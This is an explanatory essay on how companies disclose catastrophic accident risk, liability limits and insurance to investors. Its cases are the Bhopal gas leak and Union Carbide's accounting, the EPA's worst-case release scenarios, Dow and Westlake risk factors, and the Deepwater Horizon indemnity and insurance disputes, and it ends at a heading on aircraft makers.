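On the night of 2 December 1984, a storage tank at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, over the city. *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value* (Blacconiere and Patten, 1994) puts the toll at about 4,000 deaths and 200,000 injuries, though some later estimates of the deaths are much higher. Union Carbide, one of the largest American chemical makers, held 50.9 percent of the Indian company that owned the plant.

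Investors could not count on finding a warning in Union Carbide's annual report earlier that year. The SEC did not require risk factors in 10-Ks until 2005, and the accounting standard FAS 5 kept accidents that had not happened out of the accounts. A chemical company had to report what environmental rules cost it and which legal proceedings it faced, but its managers decided much of the rest. *The extent of environmental disclosures* (Riahi-Belkaoui, 2001), a study of 51 American chemical companies, classes the environmental disclosures in their 1984 10-Ks as discretionary.

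After the leak, Union Carbide charged $17.8 million against its 1984 profit. The charge did not include compensation for victims, for which the company gave no figure. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Union Carbide sets aside $37M for ‘costs’*, whose headline is in New Zealand dollars, the money was for operating, distribution and administrative costs, and the company said its insurance would compensate the victims. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the charge included $1.84 million in gifts to a relief fund and the cost of shipping toxic chemicals from French and Brazilian plants to Georgia for destruction.

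The accounting rules allowed this. When a company can estimate a probable loss only as a range, and no figure in the range is a better estimate than the others, it records the lowest. Union Carbide's officials maintained that insurance should cover all the liabilities, so by their account the lowest net cost was zero. Plaintiffs were claiming tens of billions of dollars, while many analysts expected a bill of several hundred million, of which insurers would pay about $200 million.

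In February 1989, Union Carbide and its Indian affiliate settled for $470 million. The analysts' estimates had been far closer than those of the company or the plaintiffs. If the analysts were also right about the insurance, the two companies had to pay some $270 million themselves, more than half the settlement, despite the assurance of complete cover. Union Carbide could afford it. The company had earned $323 million in 1984, and in August 1985 it announced a restructuring that would cost $990 million, according to the Los Angeles Times.

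The most useful number for an investor in January 1985 would have been the total limit of Union Carbide's liability policies. The company could have disclosed it without predicting anything, and investors could then have tested the claim of complete insurance cover against any size of verdict they thought plausible.

When Dow agreed to buy Union Carbide in 1999, Union Carbide stated in the merger agreement that it faced no civil or criminal proceedings except those not "reasonably likely to have a Material Adverse Effect". *Bhopal Liabilities not Revealed / Corporate Veil and Possible Trading Fraud Issues*, a page on a campaign site for the survivors, objects that a criminal case over the Bhopal leak was still pending in India, and notes that shareholders sued in May 2000. Such a clause lets a company leave a pending case unnamed, so readers cannot tell whether its lawyers judged the case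 immaterial or never considered it.

### Did investors reward companies that had disclosed more?

Bhopal also let researchers test whether disclosure affects share prices, because every chemical company's shareholders learned on the same day that one leak could kill thousands and that governments would probably tighten the rules. Blacconiere and Patten studied how the share prices of chemical companies other than Union Carbide reacted.

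Studies of this type compare a share's return with the return it would normally have had, given how the market moved. If the market rises by 1 percent on the day of some news and a share that usually tracks the market falls by 2 percent, the share's abnormal return is −3 percent. Researchers add up these abnormal returns over the days around the event and check whether the totals differ between groups of companies.

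Blacconiere and Patten found a significant negative market reaction across the industry. Companies with more extensive environmental disclosures in their last financial report before the leak lost less than companies with sparser ones. One explanation is that investors took fuller disclosure as a sign that managers understood the hazards and had prepared for stricter rules. If so, this financial benefit of disclosure arises only after another company's disaster.

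But companies chose how much to disclose. Safer companies may have disclosed more because they had less to hide, and investors could have been responding to their safety rather than their disclosures. Riahi-Belkaoui's results count against the simplest version of this objection. In his sample, the companies that disclosed more had higher regulatory costs and greater exposure to environmental risk. If the same was true of the companies that Blacconiere and Patten studied, those that disclosed more lost less even though they faced higher costs and greater risk.

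A subtler version of the objection still applies. A company that already spends heavily on compliance has less to fear from new rules than a competitor that has so far escaped them, and it also has more to write about in its 10-K. Investors who knew about the spending from other sources would then have marked its shares down less even if the company had left the spending out of its 10-K. Exposure to environmental risk is also a poor measure of accident safety, since a company can own many contaminated old dumps and still run its reactors and storage tanks carefully.

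A partial check comes from 1986, when Congress expanded the Superfund law, which makes companies pay to clean up contaminated sites. *Environmental Information and Market Reactions to Environmental Legislation* found that share prices reacted more negatively for chemical companies with greater exposure to Superfund costs, measured from EPA data. It also found some evidence that the reaction was less negative for companies with more extensive disclosures in their 10-Ks. Riahi-Belkaoui found that companies with greater exposure tend to disclose more, so it is less likely that disclosure was only a sign of low exposure, though it could still have been a sign of good management.

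*Contagion Effects in the Chemical Industry Following the Bhopal Disaster* (Kalra, Henderson and Raines, 1995) confirmed that the shock spread to other producers but found the effects economically small. Later gains completely offset the initial losses of the companies other than Union Carbide. On this evidence, companies that disclosed more avoided part of a temporary fall in share prices, which mattered mainly to shareholders who had to sell in December 1984.

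*Differences in Social‐Cost Disclosures* bears more directly on whether companies should publish numbers. It examined cotton textile companies when a new environmental standard threatened to raise their costs. Investors reacted less negatively to companies that had quantified the possible financial impact than to those that had given other kinds of information. But the cost of meeting a standard is much easier to estimate than the cost of an explosion, and a company that can quantify its compliance costs may also be better able to pay them. Together, these studies give managers some reason to think that candour won't hurt their share price, but only weak evidence that it helps.

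### The worst case that a plant must describe

Congress responded to Bhopal, and to several accidents in the United States, by adding section 112(r) to the Clean Air Act in 1990. The EPA created its Risk Management Program under that section. DLA Piper's *EPA proposes revisions to the prescriptive Risk Management Program* (2026) describes the programme as one of the agency's main tools for evaluating how plants prevent and respond to chemical accidents. The programme applies to fixed sites that hold more than a threshold amount of any of about 140 toxic or flammable substances. Each site's owner must send the EPA a plan and renew it at least every five years.

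Each plan contains a worst-case release scenario, and the regulation fixes most of the assumptions:

1. The owner takes the largest quantity held in any single vessel or pipe and assumes that all of it escapes. A toxic gas escapes within ten minutes.
2. The weather is bad for the neighbours. The wind blows at only 1.5 metres a second and the air is very stable, so the cloud thins out slowly.
3. Only passive safeguards count, such as a wall around a tank. The owner may not assume that a pump, an alarm or an operator will work.
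4. The owner calculates how far the cloud travels before it thins to a concentration that the EPA has set for each substance, below which most people could breathe it for an hour without serious lasting harm. For an explosion, the limit is the distance at which the blast could still break windows and injure people.
5. The owner draws a circle of that radius around the plant, estimates how many people live inside it, and notes any schools, hospitals and parks.

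The third assumption fits what happened at Bhopal. The plant had a refrigeration unit to keep the chemical cool, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. None stopped the leak, partly because managers had taken some of them out of service.

The owner must also describe more likely accidents, called alternative scenarios, such as a split transfer hose or an overfilled tank. There must be at least one for each toxic substance and one for all the flammable substances together. Each must reach beyond the plant's fence unless no realistic accident would. The owner can assume typical weather and take into account active safeguards like sprinklers and automatic shut-off valves. Readers can compare these scenarios with the worst-case ones to see roughly how much depends on those safeguards working.

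The EPA does not ask for the probability of either scenario, whereas nuclear risk assessments are built around frequencies. Nor does it ask what the accident would cost. The population figure also needs some care. Suppose the worst-case distance is 10 miles and 1,000 people live in each square mile. The circle then contains

π × 10² × 1,000 ≈ 314,000 people.

The wind would carry the cloud over only part of the circle. If the cloud spread over a 20-degree wedge, it would reach one-eighteenth of the circle, or about 17,000 people, many of them indoors. A newspaper that reported 314,000 people "at risk" would be correct, but readers would probably picture an accident much larger than any single release could cause. The scenario can also understate the danger, because it covers only one vessel and leaves out a fire or earthquake that ruptures several at once.

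### Who may read the scenarios

The EPA originally intended to publish the plans on the internet. The FBI and others warned that a searchable national list of worst cases would help terrorists choose targets. In August 1999 Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act, which exempted the scenarios from freedom-of-information requests. The public can still read them on paper in federal reading rooms after showing identification. Readers may take notes but not make copies, and they may read the scenarios of up to ten plants a month, not counting plants near where they live or work.

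An analyst could use the reading rooms to study a listed company, but probably few do. A company with 40 covered plants would take four months. The analyst would then know how far a worst-case release from each plant could reach, but not the odds of a release, the likely damages or the company's insurance, and would have to start again after the next round of updates.

The restrictions apply to government officials and the researchers they give the data to, not to the companies. A company may publish its own scenarios at any time, and the restrictions then no longer apply to that information. The 1999 Act even required most plants to hold a public meeting within six months and summarise their scenarios for the neighbours. Federal secrecy therefore can't explain why a company leaves the scenarios out of its 10-K.

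Companies could still have good security reasons to leave out some details. A list of tanks, contents and distances would help an attacker far more than a shareholder. But a company could report how many of its plants have a worst case that reaches beyond the fence, and the largest population within reach of any one of them, without naming the plant. Investors could compare these figures between companies and from year to year.

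The rest of the programme has changed with almost every administration. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) reports that the EPA tightened the rules in 2017, loosened them in 2019 and tightened them again in 2024, and that many of the 2017 provisions never took effect. Each change led to lawsuits, most of which are still pending but dormant. The 2024 rule allowed people who live, work or spend a lot of time within six miles of a plant to ask it for information about its chemicals, past accidents and emergency plans.

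In February 2026 the agency proposed to reverse much of this. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) would change the provisions on safer technology and the availability of information, among others. The comment period had closed by August, and in *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), Spencer Fane expected a final rule before the end of the year. Sidley expected that rule to be challenged in court too. Shareholders have little at stake in the dispute over information, because few of them live within six miles of their companies' plants. The duty to prepare a worst-case scenario predates the revisions of 2017, 2019 and 2024, and all three kept it.

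### What Dow and Westlake tell investors

Dow has owned Union Carbide since 2001. Its 10-K for 2025 covers plant accidents under the heading "Operational Event". Dow says that causes including maintenance, transport, cyberattacks, the use of AI in process controls, pandemics and storms could result in an event that "could negatively impact operations, neighbors or the public at large". The passage does not contain the words "explosion", "fire" or "toxic". Dow also discusses hurricanes on the Gulf Coast, the only place it names, and how they have disrupted its production. It does not say there whether it has insurance against a major accident.

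A reader could easily take this for a warning about supply problems. The phrase "neighbors or the public at large" is the only hint that people outside the plant could be hurt, and even there the stated consequence is a negative impact on results.

The same risk factors are much more exact about harm that has already happened. Union Carbide's asbestos liability, including future defence and processing costs, was $708 million at the end of 2025, down from $791 million a year earlier. Dow gives no figure for an accident that has not happened, calling it only "significant". This difference closely follows the accounting rules, since asbestos claims arise from past exposure and decades of lawsuits have made them possible to estimate.

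Westlake, a producer of chlorine, PVC plastic and building products, is blunter. In its 10-K for 2025, it lists explosions, fires, pipeline ruptures and releases of toxic gases, and says that they can kill people and destroy property. It adds that losing any one of its chemical plants for an extended period would have a material adverse effect on the company. This is useful information about how concentrated the business is, but it would be more useful if Westlake said which plants matter most, because the statement covers its smallest chemical plant as well as its largest.

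Westlake also says, in general terms, that it buys property, business interruption and casualty insurance but is not fully insured against every hazard. Its deductibles, the part of a loss that it bears itself, have risen because of market conditions and past claims. It has decided that full terrorism cover is not worth the price, which is very high "especially for chemical facilities", so it carries part of that risk itself. It warns that after an attack it could be liable for injuries from a "catastrophic release", which is the closest that either company comes to describing an accident on the scale of Bhopal.

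| | Plan filed with the EPA | Dow's risk factors | Westlake's risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | Named | Not named | Not named |
| What escapes | Substance and quantity | Not stated | "Toxic or hazardous substances or gases" |
| People within reach | Estimated number | "Neighbors or the public at large" | Possible loss of life |
| Insurance for an accident | Not required | Not stated | Types of cover, no limits |
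| Retention | Not required | Not stated | Rising, no amount |
| Cost of the accident | Not required | Not stated | Not stated |
| Probability | Not required | Not stated | Not stated |

Both companies can be precise. Westlake reports in its risk factors that Britain charges a 56.01 percent duty on its PVC resin. It must also know its exact policy limits and deductibles, because it negotiates them with insurers.

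Companies might object that publishing a policy limit would tell plaintiffs how much to demand. This concern has some merit before a lawsuit starts, but the federal rules of civil procedure require a defendant to hand over, early in the case and without being asked, any insurance policy that might cover the judgment. After a serious accident, the plaintiffs' lawyers would soon know the limit, while shareholders might still not know it. Companies might also worry about showing competitors how they buy insurance, though a single total for liability cover would reveal little.

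### What limits the bill when the law does not

The limit of a chemical company's liability depends on courts, insurers and the company's ability to pay, and nobody knows that limit in advance. Bhopal shows how widely the possible limits can vary.

The $470 million settlement comes to about $2,300 for each of the 204,000 people in Blacconiere and Patten's estimate of the dead and injured. Suppose instead that American courts had awarded $1 million for each death and $50,000 for each injury. The total would have been

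4,000 × $1 million + 200,000 × $50,000 = $14 billion,

or about thirty times the settlement. It would also have exceeded Union Carbide's sales for the whole of 1984, which NZPA-Reuter put at $9.5 billion. In 1986 a federal judge in New York sent the American lawsuits to India, where awards were much lower. That ruling probably did more to limit the bill than any insurance policy, and no one reading a 10-K for 1983 could have predicted it.

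If the bill had been $14 billion, Union Carbide could have filed for bankruptcy. Time's *A Calamity for Union Carbide* reported speculation on Wall Street that it might do so to avoid some of the damages. Manville, an asbestos producer, had filed in 1982, which protected its profits from legal claims while it negotiated. Union Carbide strongly denied that it was considering bankruptcy. Still, any company whose liability exceeds its assets has this option, and it crudely caps what the company pays, because the victims have to divide whatever assets remain.

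Corporate structure can also limit a parent company's losses. Union Carbide owned just over half of the company that ran the Bhopal plant, and argued that this affiliate was responsible for operating it. A parent that wins such an argument can lose only its stake in the affiliate. To judge this protection, investors need to know which subsidiary owns each hazardous plant and whether the parent has guaranteed that subsidiary's debts. This is usually hard to find in a consolidated 10-K, which reports the group as if it were one company.

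India's Supreme Court upheld the Bhopal settlement in 1991 and, according to a chronology published by Union Carbide, required the Indian government to make up any shortfall in the fund, "however unlikely". It also ordered the government to spend part of the fund on medical insurance for 100,000 people who might develop symptoms later, and asked the companies to pay about $17 million towards a hospital, which they agreed to do. In 2010 the government tried to reopen the settlement to obtain more money. The court refused in 2023, leaving the government and the survivors to bear the cost of any harm the fund had not covered.

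## Offshore drillers before and after Deepwater Horizon: who pays, and up to what limit

The Deepwater Horizon accident of 2010 showed that the contracts, legal limits and insurance that divide the cost of an offshore drilling accident were less certain than they looked. Before work starts, drilling companies sign a contract that assigns each kind of loss to one company or another. The contract is meant to remove some of the uncertainty that Union Carbide's shareholders faced over Bhopal, when they could not have known which country's courts would decide what the company owed. American law also limits the damages that a company owes after an oil spill. In principle, an investor could combine the contract, the legal limit and the insurance to work out what each company would pay for a blowout, an uncontrolled flow of oil and gas from a well.

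The Deepwater Horizon was a floating rig owned by Transocean, the world's largest offshore driller. BP had hired it to drill the Macondo well, about 40 miles off Louisiana. BP was the operator, the company that plans a well and directs the work on it. On 20 April 2010 the well blew out and the rig exploded. The explosion killed 11 people and injured 17, according to *The BP Oil Spill* (Heflin and Wallace, 2017), an accounting study of how the accident affected other oil companies. The rig sank two days later, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for almost three months.

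By the end of 2010 BP had recorded a charge of $40.9 billion for the spill, and the total later rose to about $65 billion. Going by the share price and share count in its 10-K for 2009, Transocean (2010) had a market value two months before the accident of

321.6 million shares × $85.12 ≈ $27.4 billion.

BP's charge for 2010 alone was about one and a half times that. Transocean's survival therefore depended on BP paying for the oil.

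### How a drilling contract divides the losses

Rig owners and oil companies usually agree that each will pay for injuries to its own employees and damage to its own property, whoever caused the accident. Under this arrangement, known as "knock for knock", the companies don't have to argue over blame after every injury, and each can insure the people and equipment it knows best. The contract must also assign the remaining losses, of which pollution can be by far the largest. Transocean explained how its contracts did this in its 10-K for 2010.

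| Loss | Who normally pays |
|---|---|
| Injuries to the rig owner's crew, damage to the rig | Rig owner |
| Injuries to the oil company's staff, damage to its equipment | Oil company |
| Pollution from fluids kept on the rig, such as diesel | Rig owner |
| Pollution from oil and gas in the reservoir | Oil company |
| Regaining control of the well, damage to the reservoir, lost oil | Oil company |
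| Redrilling a damaged well | Mostly shared: the rig owner redrills at a reduced daily rate |

The division reflects what each company stands to gain. The operator keeps the oil, while the rig owner earns a fixed daily rate, which for the Deepwater Horizon was about half a million dollars. At that rate, the rig would have had to work for 224 years, with no expenses, to earn $40.9 billion. A driller that accepted the risk of pollution from the well would have to charge far more, and it probably still couldn't pay for a large spill.

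In some contracts Transocean had agreed to pay part of the operator's share, up to a maximum that was usually $5 million or less. Investors can rely on that limit only if the operator keeps its promise to pay the rest. An indemnity does not stop fishermen or the government from suing the rig owner. It only entitles the rig owner to recover the money from the operator. In December 2010 the Justice Department sued Transocean, BP and others, claiming that each was liable for all of the clean-up costs and damages. If the government had won on that point and BP had gone bankrupt, Transocean could have had to pay the full amount.

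The customer may also refuse to pay. When Transocean asked BP to honour the indemnity, BP's lawyers replied that BP could not yet tell whether it had to. They suggested that Transocean might have lost its protection by breaching the contract, increasing BP's risks or acting with gross negligence, an extreme lack of care. Courts dislike indemnities for gross negligence because a company that can pass on the cost of its recklessness has less reason to be careful.

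In January 2012 Carl Barbier, the federal judge in charge of the spill litigation, ruled mostly for Transocean. BP had to cover compensation claims for oil from the well, even if Transocean had been grossly negligent, but not punitive damages or civil penalties under the Clean Water Act. A year later Transocean agreed to pay the government $1.4 billion in civil and criminal penalties, 280 times the usual $5 million maximum, which applied only to losses that one company could pass to another. The indemnity still protected Transocean from much larger losses, since $1.4 billion is only about 3 percent of the charge BP recorded in 2010.

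### Transocean's warnings in 2009 and 2010

Transocean published its 10-K for 2009 about eight weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion. The company listed operating hazards fourteenth among its risk factors, after the difficulty of obtaining work visas, but the warning was better than its position suggests. Transocean named blowouts, fires and oil spills, and wrote that pollution risks "generally are not totally insurable". It said its policies had annual limits and large deductibles, and it would bear any loss above the limits. It also warned that an accident might reduce the company's value by more than its insurance would pay.

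The risk factor gave no amounts and described the deductible only as "large." An investor who read it carefully would have known that a blowout could badly hurt the company, but not whether the insurance limit was $100 million or $10 billion.

The first four risk factors in Transocean's 10-K for 2010 all concerned Macondo. Transocean also made a small change to its warning about indemnities. In the 10-K for 2009 it had warned that customers might not be "financially able to indemnify us". In the 10-K for 2010 it added that they might not "otherwise honor their contractual indemnity obligations". Before the accident Transocean had warned mainly about customers that could not pay, and had mentioned only in passing that an indemnity might be unenforceable. BP could pay but might refuse to. It was also Transocean's largest customer, with 10 percent of revenue and $2.9 billion of future contracts,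 so a legal fight with BP was risky in itself.

Transocean also gave exact amounts for what the accident had cost it so far:

- $65 million for insurance deductibles
- $26 million for higher insurance premiums
- $22 million for lawyers, after insurance recoveries
- $24 million mainly for its own investigation

These come to $137 million. Transocean had also lost about $590 million of future revenue from the rig and had no insurance for lost business. But insurers paid $560 million for the rig itself, which was more than its value in the accounts, so Transocean recorded a $267 million gain from losing the rig. An investor who looked only at the early accounts could have concluded that the accident had cost the company very little.

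The deductibles are the most useful of these amounts for judging the earlier warning. Transocean's managers must have known them in February 2010, since the insurance policies stated them, but they became public only as a cost, after the company had paid them. If the warning had included them, a reader would have learned that a major accident would cost the driller tens of millions of dollars before its insurers paid anything. That is an unwelcome but affordable amount for a company of that size, and the loss above the policy limits would still have been unknown. Westlake, the chemical producer, also describes its deductibles without giving amounts, and Transocean's experience suggests that Westlake's investors could learn something similar from them.

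In February 2010 Transocean had also announced a plan to return about $1 billion to shareholders in four instalments, starting in July. On 28 June the Justice Department asked it for advance notice of any unusual transfer of cash or other assets. The request makes sense because money is much harder for victims to recover once a company has paid it to shareholders. A company's ability to pay for an accident therefore depends partly on how much it decides to pay shareholders, which investors cannot learn from an insurance limit.

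In a 2011 filing on executive pay, Transocean called 2010 its "best year in safety performance". Nine of the eleven people killed on Deepwater Horizon that year were Transocean employees. gCaptain, a shipping news site, reported that executives received two-thirds of their target safety bonus and that the company soon regretted the wording. Transocean had judged its safety record mainly by rates of recorded incidents, which include many small injuries and hardly change when one rig explodes. A falling injury rate can therefore be accurate and still give investors almost no information about the chance of a blowout.

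Transocean's competitors lost business too. The government stopped some drilling in the Gulf from May to October 2010, and new safety rules delayed permits after that. Ensco, a driller now called Valaris, told shareholders in its 2010 annual report that it had been the first to resume approved work during the moratorium. Drillers were exposed to each other's accidents, much as nuclear operators are, but no law stated in advance how much a driller could lose. Transocean's *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2014), which covers 2013, still listed the Macondo accident first among the subjects of its forward-looking statements.

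### The $75 million limit on damages

Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska. Under the Act, the company responsible for an offshore well must pay the whole cost of cleaning up a spill, whether or not it was at fault. It must also pay for other harm, such as lost profits, damaged property and injury to natural resources, but in 2010 the Act's limit on this liability was $75 million per accident.

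Suppose a spill costs $2 billion to clean up and does $3 billion of other damage. A company protected by the limit would pay

$2 billion + $0.075 billion = $2.075 billion.

Victims could then turn to a federal fund, financed by a tax on oil, that could pay up to $1 billion per accident in 2010. That would leave about $1.9 billion of harm that nobody had to pay for under the Act, though victims might recover some of it under state law.

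The limit resembles the one in the Price-Anderson Act, but an investor could rely on it much less. A company loses it if gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a violation of a federal safety rule, even by a contractor, caused the spill. It can also lose the limit by failing to report the spill or to cooperate with the clean-up. Investigators of a major blowout are quite likely to find that somebody broke a rule, so the limit is least reliable after the accidents for which a company would need it most. A nuclear operator keeps its limit even if it was careless, which is why Constellation can publish a maximum bill for the public's claims and an oil company cannot.

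BP gave up the limit voluntarily. On 30 April 2010 its chief executive, Tony Hayward, told Reuters, "We are taking full responsibility for the spill and we will clean it up," as quoted in Vote Smart's *Letter to BP CEO Tony Hayward*. In June BP agreed with the White House to set aside $20 billion for claims, 267 times the limit. In October it told the court that it would not rely on the limit, but denied that it had been grossly negligent. Giving up the limit probably cost BP less than the difference between $20 billion and $75 million. It was already doubtful that the limit would apply, and BP could hardly offer Gulf Coast businesses a total of $75 million if it wanted to keep drilling in American waters. In 2014 Barbier found that BP had been grossly negligent, so it would have lost the limit anyway.

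Investors who read the Act closely could still have underestimated what BP would pay by billions, because they would also have had to predict how its managers would react to political pressure. BP could afford to pay more than the limit. A small oil company in the same position might have fought to have the limit applied or gone bankrupt, and its shareholders could not have learned from the Act which was more likely.

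In May 2010 Transocean sought a different limit, asking a court to cap its liability at about $27 million under an 1851 law. That law limits a shipowner's liability to the value of the ship after the accident plus its earnings from the voyage. The rig had sunk and was worth nothing. Congress had excluded Oil Pollution Act claims from this protection, and Barbier later denied it for the remaining claims. Depending on which law applied and whether the indemnity held, Transocean's maximum liability could have been from $27 million to more than the company was worth.

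A Senate energy committee hearing on 25 May 2010 covered a bill to raise offshore liability limits (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *Senate Hearing 111-679, Part 3*, 2010). By June the White House supported removing the $75 million limit, according to a working paper by Heflin and Wallace. The main objection was that smaller companies could not buy enough insurance to satisfy a much higher limit and would have to leave the Gulf to companies as large as BP. *Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill Disaster*, a Congressional Research Service report (King 2010), listed insurers' capacity and the effect on domestic energy production among the issues for Congress. The objection has some merit, but it also implies that some companies drill only because other people bear part of the risk.

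Congress kept the limit, and the Interior Department raised it for inflation, to about $134 million at the end of 2014 and about $168 million in 2023. The Act had called for regular inflation adjustments, but before 2014 nobody had made one for offshore wells in over twenty years. Even the 2023 limit is less than 1 percent of the $20 billion that BP set aside.

### Whose insurance was it?

BP had almost no insurance of its own. For years it had said in its annual reports that it generally bought insurance only where a law or contract required it, because it did not consider outside insurance an economical way to pay for losses. This approach makes sense for a very large company, because insurers charge more than they expect to pay out, and none would have sold BP a policy big enough to cover Macondo. After the spill, the Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources noted that the insurers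 of BP's two partners in the well were exposed to about $1.4 billion in losses, or 3.4 percent of the charge BP took for the spill.

BP's statement was more informative than many longer ones. Shareholders could tell from it that BP would bear nearly all of a $10 billion loss itself, apart from what it could recover from its partners and contractors, so they did not need to know a policy limit or a deductible. They still did not know how likely such an accident was.

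After the accident, BP tried to claim on $50 million of Transocean's primary liability cover and $700 million of its excess cover, which pays only after the primary cover has run out. Together these made up three-quarters of Transocean's liability insurance. Oil companies usually require a driller to add them to its policies, and Transocean had added BP. In its 10-K for 2010, Transocean warned that BP's claim could leave it with less cover, and that other companies might claim as well.

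The dispute was over whether the drilling contract limited BP's cover under Transocean's insurance policies. The policies covered any company that Transocean had agreed by contract to insure, and their wording did not restrict which of that company's liabilities were covered. The drilling contract required Transocean to insure BP, but only for liabilities that Transocean had taken on in the contract. Those included pollution from the rig but not pollution from the well, which BP had taken on. BP argued that the court should look only at the policies, which would have let it claim for oil from the well. Transocean and its insurers replied that BP was insured only because of the contract, so the contract's restriction applied too.

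Barbier ruled against BP in 2011, but a federal appeals court ruled for BP in March 2013. That August, the appeals court withdrew its decision and asked the Texas Supreme Court how Texas law treated such policies. In February 2015 the Texas court agreed with Transocean and the insurers that the policies incorporated the contract's restriction, so BP had no cover for the oil that came out of the well.

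For almost five years, it was unclear whether $750 million of insurance was mainly for Transocean or was also available to BP. The money would have paid 1.8 percent of BP's 2010 charge, but it was most of Transocean's liability insurance for injured workers and other claimants. If Transocean had published its full liability limit of $1 billion, the figure would have been correct throughout but could still have misled shareholders, who would have assumed that all of it was available to the company.

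A driller could avoid this by stating who else may claim on its policies and for what. Stating whether the limit applies to each accident or to a whole year would also help. Transocean's cover had annual limits, so one accident might have used up much of the cover for a second in the same year. However, a company's lawyers may be reluctant to describe contract terms they expect to argue about in court.

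### What regulators, investors and the SEC asked for

The Interior Department's first response resembled the EPA's worst-case rules for chemical plants. Pearson and Shaw (2016), in *"Blowout Scenario" and "Worst Case Discharge Scenario" Reporting Requirements*, describe the new instructions for drilling on the outer continental shelf, the federal seabed beyond state waters. A company that wants to drill there must estimate how fast and for how long oil could escape from a blowout, and explain how it would stop the flow, including how long it would take to drill a relief well.

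These numbers would be useful to investors, because they allow a rough estimate of cost. The government estimated in 2010 that about 4.9 million barrels had escaped from Macondo. BP's charge for that year therefore came to

$40.9 billion ÷ 4.9 million ≈ $8,300 a barrel.

Suppose another company reports that its worst blowout would release 20,000 barrels a day for 60 days, or 1.2 million barrels. At BP's cost per barrel, the accident would cost about $10 billion. The true figure could easily be several times higher or lower, since a spill far from shore does less damage and BP's charge included penalties that another company might avoid. But an investor could use this estimate to judge whether the company was likely to survive its worst case, which they couldn't do with a sentence about "material adverse effects".

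The law already requires operators to show that they could pay between $35 million and $150 million for a worst-case spill, depending on how much oil could escape. The highest requirement would have covered less than 1 percent of BP's $20 billion claims fund, and is much lower than the $500 million of insurance that each large nuclear site must carry.

Investors wanted more of this information. In August 2010 a group of them wrote to oil companies about their safety plans, and most of the group also wrote to 26 insurers, according to Claims Journal's *Investors Seek Oil Firms’ Safety Plans, Insurers’ Underwriting Plans* (2010). Rob McCord, the Pennsylvania state treasurer, said he would probably not have invested in a driller that disclosed a plan to plug a well with "golf balls, hair clippings and shredded tires". BP had tried something close to that. McCord's remark is a good argument for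 disclosing response plans, though a company with a weak plan might prefer not to disclose it because it could lose investors.

Later that year, investors asked the presidential commission on the spill to support a disclosure rule. According to 3BL Media's *Major Investors Urge Oil Spill Commission to Seek SEC-Required Disclosure*, they wanted oil companies to report the safety record of their offshore projects, their spending on prevention, their spill response plans, and how they chose and supervised contractors. They pointed to the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress had passed in July and which required mining companies to report safety violations and deaths in their SEC filings. The final law covered only mines, but Heflin and Wallace report that Senator Robert Byrd's original proposal, made in May after a coal mine explosion in his state killed 29 people, also covered companies that operate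 oil rigs.

Without such a rule, the SEC's staff relied on comment letters, in which they ask a company to explain or add to its filings. In 2010 and 2011 they asked offshore companies about their insurance limits, indemnities and plans for responding to a spill. These questions came closer than any general rule to covering what a catastrophic accident would cost a company. But a comment letter does not oblige other companies to disclose the same information, or the recipient to keep disclosing it in later years.

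Companies wrote more about spills after Deepwater Horizon. Heflin and Wallace compared 10-Ks from before and after the accident for 157 oil and gas companies, of which 27 drilled offshore in American waters. After the accident, six more of these 27 mentioned a disaster plan or the laws requiring one. Their average score for detail, on a scale from 0 (no mention) to 3 (a detailed description), rose by 0.85. Companies without American offshore operations also increased their disclosure, but by much less.

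Companies became more willing to describe what they would do after a spill, but the study found no significant increase in the share that gave amounts for environmental spending or liabilities. Heflin and Wallace explain the change as a voluntary response to worried investors. Pressure from the SEC is another possible explanation, at least for the offshore companies, because its staff were writing to some of them about the same subject at the same time.

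In the published version, Heflin and Wallace found that companies with worse environmental records were more likely to expand their disclosures about disaster plans. Their environmental performance later improved, so they were not only trying to look responsible, as their poor records might have suggested. Managers may have made improvements because they felt bound by a plan they had described in public, or they may have decided to improve first and then written about it. The results fit either explanation, and regulators were also pushing the whole industry to be more careful.

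### Did fuller disclosure protect share prices?

The spill let researchers repeat the Bhopal share-price study in another industry. In their working paper, Heflin and Wallace examined 162 oil and gas companies other than BP. They measured abnormal returns over the eight trading days after the explosion, adjusting for movements in the oil price and the stock market.

The industry as a whole did not lose a significant amount, but the 29 companies with offshore operations in American waters lost 5.65 percent on average. The same calculation for 39 other eight-day periods in 2008 and 2009 produced no result as extreme. Investors apparently expected stricter rules or more accidents offshore, and did not much change their view of companies that drilled only on land or abroad.

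Heflin and Wallace then gave each company a disclosure score from 0 to 7, with one point for each of seven items. They looked for these in the company's last 10-K before the spill, except for a sustainability report, which they looked for on its website. Their simplest comparison implies that offshore companies with low scores lost an average of 8.2 percent, while those with scores above the median lost 1.5 percent. For a company worth $10 billion, the difference would be $670 million.

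That is a large effect, but it is based on 29 companies, and it weakened or disappeared in some versions of the analysis that adjusted for company size. The adjustment matters because large companies tend to disclose more and are also better able to survive a drilling ban. The losses were also short-lived. Over the 71 trading days to the end of July, the offshore companies lost an average of 0.9 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. As after Bhopal, fuller disclosure at best reduced shareholders' temporary losses.

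Garner and Lacina (2019), in *Environmental disclosures and changes in firm value*, found the opposite for the same accident. Companies with more environmental disclosure in their 10-Ks had worse share-price reactions over several periods, including one from the explosion until early August. They suggest that companies facing more environmental risk may disclose more because of that risk, or to make themselves look better than they are. Either explanation could also apply to some of the companies in Heflin and Wallace's sample. Studies of this accident can reach opposite conclusions depending on the companies, dates and scores chosen, so they give managers little reason to expect either a reward or a penalty for candour.

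Heflin and Wallace's score is also a poor measure of the disclosures that mattered most in 2010. A company earned one point for mentioning environmental regulation and another for mentioning environmental litigation, but none for stating its insurance limit, its deductible or who would indemnify it. Transocean could have scored seven out of seven without telling shareholders that its survival would depend on BP's promise to indemnify it.

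## Aircraft makers since the 737 MAX: accident costs reported as they arise

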